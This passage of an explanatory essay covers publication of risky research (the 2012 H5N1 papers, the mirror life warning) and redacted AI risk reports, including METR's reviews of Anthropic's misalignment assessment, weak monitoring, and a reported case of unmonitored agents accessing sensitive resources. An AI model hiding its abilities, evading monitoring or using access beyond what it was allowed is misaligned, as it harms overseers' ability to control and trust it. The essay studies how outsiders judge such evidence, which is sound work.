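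The board wanted health officials and some scientists to have the full text, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 doubted that anyone could create one quickly, and preferred full publication after a delay. It was also late to start keeping the work secret, because Fouchier had described it at a conference and the public was already arguing about it from press accounts. Some of those accounts made the altered virus sound deadlier than the experiments had shown.

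In March the board read revised versions and changed its recommendation. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's, and the journals printed both within a few months. The split vote shows that giving reviewers the full text doesn't guarantee they will agree about its danger. The dispute also showed that the search for risks should start before a paper is finished. In the same month the US government told its agencies to look for such risks in the research they were funding, while there was still time to change it.

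### The mirror life warning

Life on Earth uses molecules that can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and it consistently uses one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. None exists, but by 2024 some researchers had begun early work towards making one. In December of that year, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them.

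The 38 authors included immunologists, ecologists and people who build synthetic cells, and some had long hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Most had doubted at first that the risk was serious. The group judged that nobody would be able to make mirror bacteria for at least a decade, and the Think Global Health article gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

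They went public mainly because that delay left time to prevent the danger. Also, the people most likely to create a mirror organism were well-meaning scientists, who could hardly avoid a danger they hadn't heard of, and research funders and governments couldn't restrict the work without knowing why. Secrecy would have offered little protection, since curious researchers had already had the idea. The warning created an attention hazard, but few people could act on it soon. These reasons wouldn't justify publishing details of a weapon that a small group could build next year.

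Adamala and colleagues released a long technical report with the article and asked other experts for evidence that they were wrong. Ting Zhu, a biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, has argued that mirror life is still far out of reach and that fear of it shouldn't stop research on the molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Adamala and colleagues wanted no new limits on most of that research, but they did want to restrict certain components that would bring a complete organism nearer, so the two sides disagree mostly about where to draw the line. A workshop on mirror life also prompted *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025), a commentary by three specialists in research oversight and science policy that brought people from outside the laboratory into the debate.

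Critics can also see how much the authors have left uncertain. They write that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, and give specific biological reasons that other scientists can test without building the organism. They don't estimate a probability or a death toll, so their article doesn't show how likely mirror life is to kill a tenth of humanity.

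### AI companies' risk reports

AI companies also withhold evidence when they assess their own models. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Bostrom's catalogue covers both, since it includes the risk that a rival will obtain a firm's ideas. But readers should ask which reason applies, because withholding dangerous information protects the public, while withholding commercial information mainly protects the company.

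Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, divides its argument about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) into eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Readers who can't see the evidence for a claim can still check whether the eight claims, if true, would make catastrophe unlikely. The report also includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which can hardly count as an independent check.

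METR's staff read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much and couldn't have discovered the mistake.

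Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they kept all their conclusions. But their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's report.

METR soon gained much wider access, but could then publish a smaller share of what it had learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's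 early-warning threshold.

A public statement can be true and still mislead. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader might reasonably have imagined a figure such as 1.3. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought the true figure could plausibly be above two, though it considered the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

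### What reviewers can do about missing evidence

Reviewers can at least tell readers whether the missing evidence matters. METR insists on the right to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended much on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarises what the public version left out. For the November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

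Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can, as well as their verdict. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, accepts that outsiders have to trust METR not to lie, but doesn't think they should have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence also lets outsiders notice when a company has chosen a friendly or incompetent reviewer. METR's November assessment fell well short of this standard because of the redactions. Cotra is writing about humans losing control of AI, where companies need one another's evidence to develop common safety standards. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because the evidence may help an attacker.

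Reviewers also need independence and continued access. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Companies grant access voluntarily and can narrow it. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators that November but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

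If an analyst publishes the method and keeps only some inputs secret, outsiders can work out what the secret inputs would have to be. Suppose a report puts the yearly chance of crossing the one-tenth threshold below one in 100,000. It assumes one attempt every ten years and a one-in-fifty chance that a successful attempt kills that many people, but withholds the chance that an attempt succeeds. (These numbers are invented.) That chance must be below

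0.00001 ÷ (0.1 × 0.02) = 0.005

or one in 200. By the rule of three, it would take about 600 failed attempts, and no successes, to support so low a rate from history alone. No such record exists, so the secret evidence would have to be of another kind, such as a physical limit, and a reader can ask the analyst whether it is.

A second team can also repeat the work. It should receive the question and the secret data but not the first team's answer, which might influence its own. Righetti's reviewers, by contrast, had already seen the draft estimates. If the two teams disagree widely, they can publish the size of the gap without revealing anything dangerous. Agreement is weaker evidence when both teams rely on the same flawed data.

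### How much is a redacted claim worth?

A claim is still some evidence when the data behind it is secret, and its strength depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that a company would call its model safe 95% of the time if it was safe and 60% of the time if it wasn't. A reader who started at 50% should become about 61% confident that the model is safe. If outside reviewers with full access would agree 90% of the time when the model was safe and 30% when it wasn't, their agreement alone would raise the same reader from 50% to 75%. A reader who hears both verdicts shouldn't simply add the two gains, because the reviewers may have relied on the company's own data.

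Admissions that embarrass a company deserve more trust, since few companies would invent them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several from the August report, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. These admissions don't show that the company disclosed its worst problems, and Mowshowitz's favourable view of the report assumes that the company didn't silently omit them.

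The reasons reviewers give can be more useful than their verdict. METR agreed about July mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so an outsider who can't see the withheld examples can still infer that the reassurance will weaken as the models improve, unless the company's safeguards improve too.
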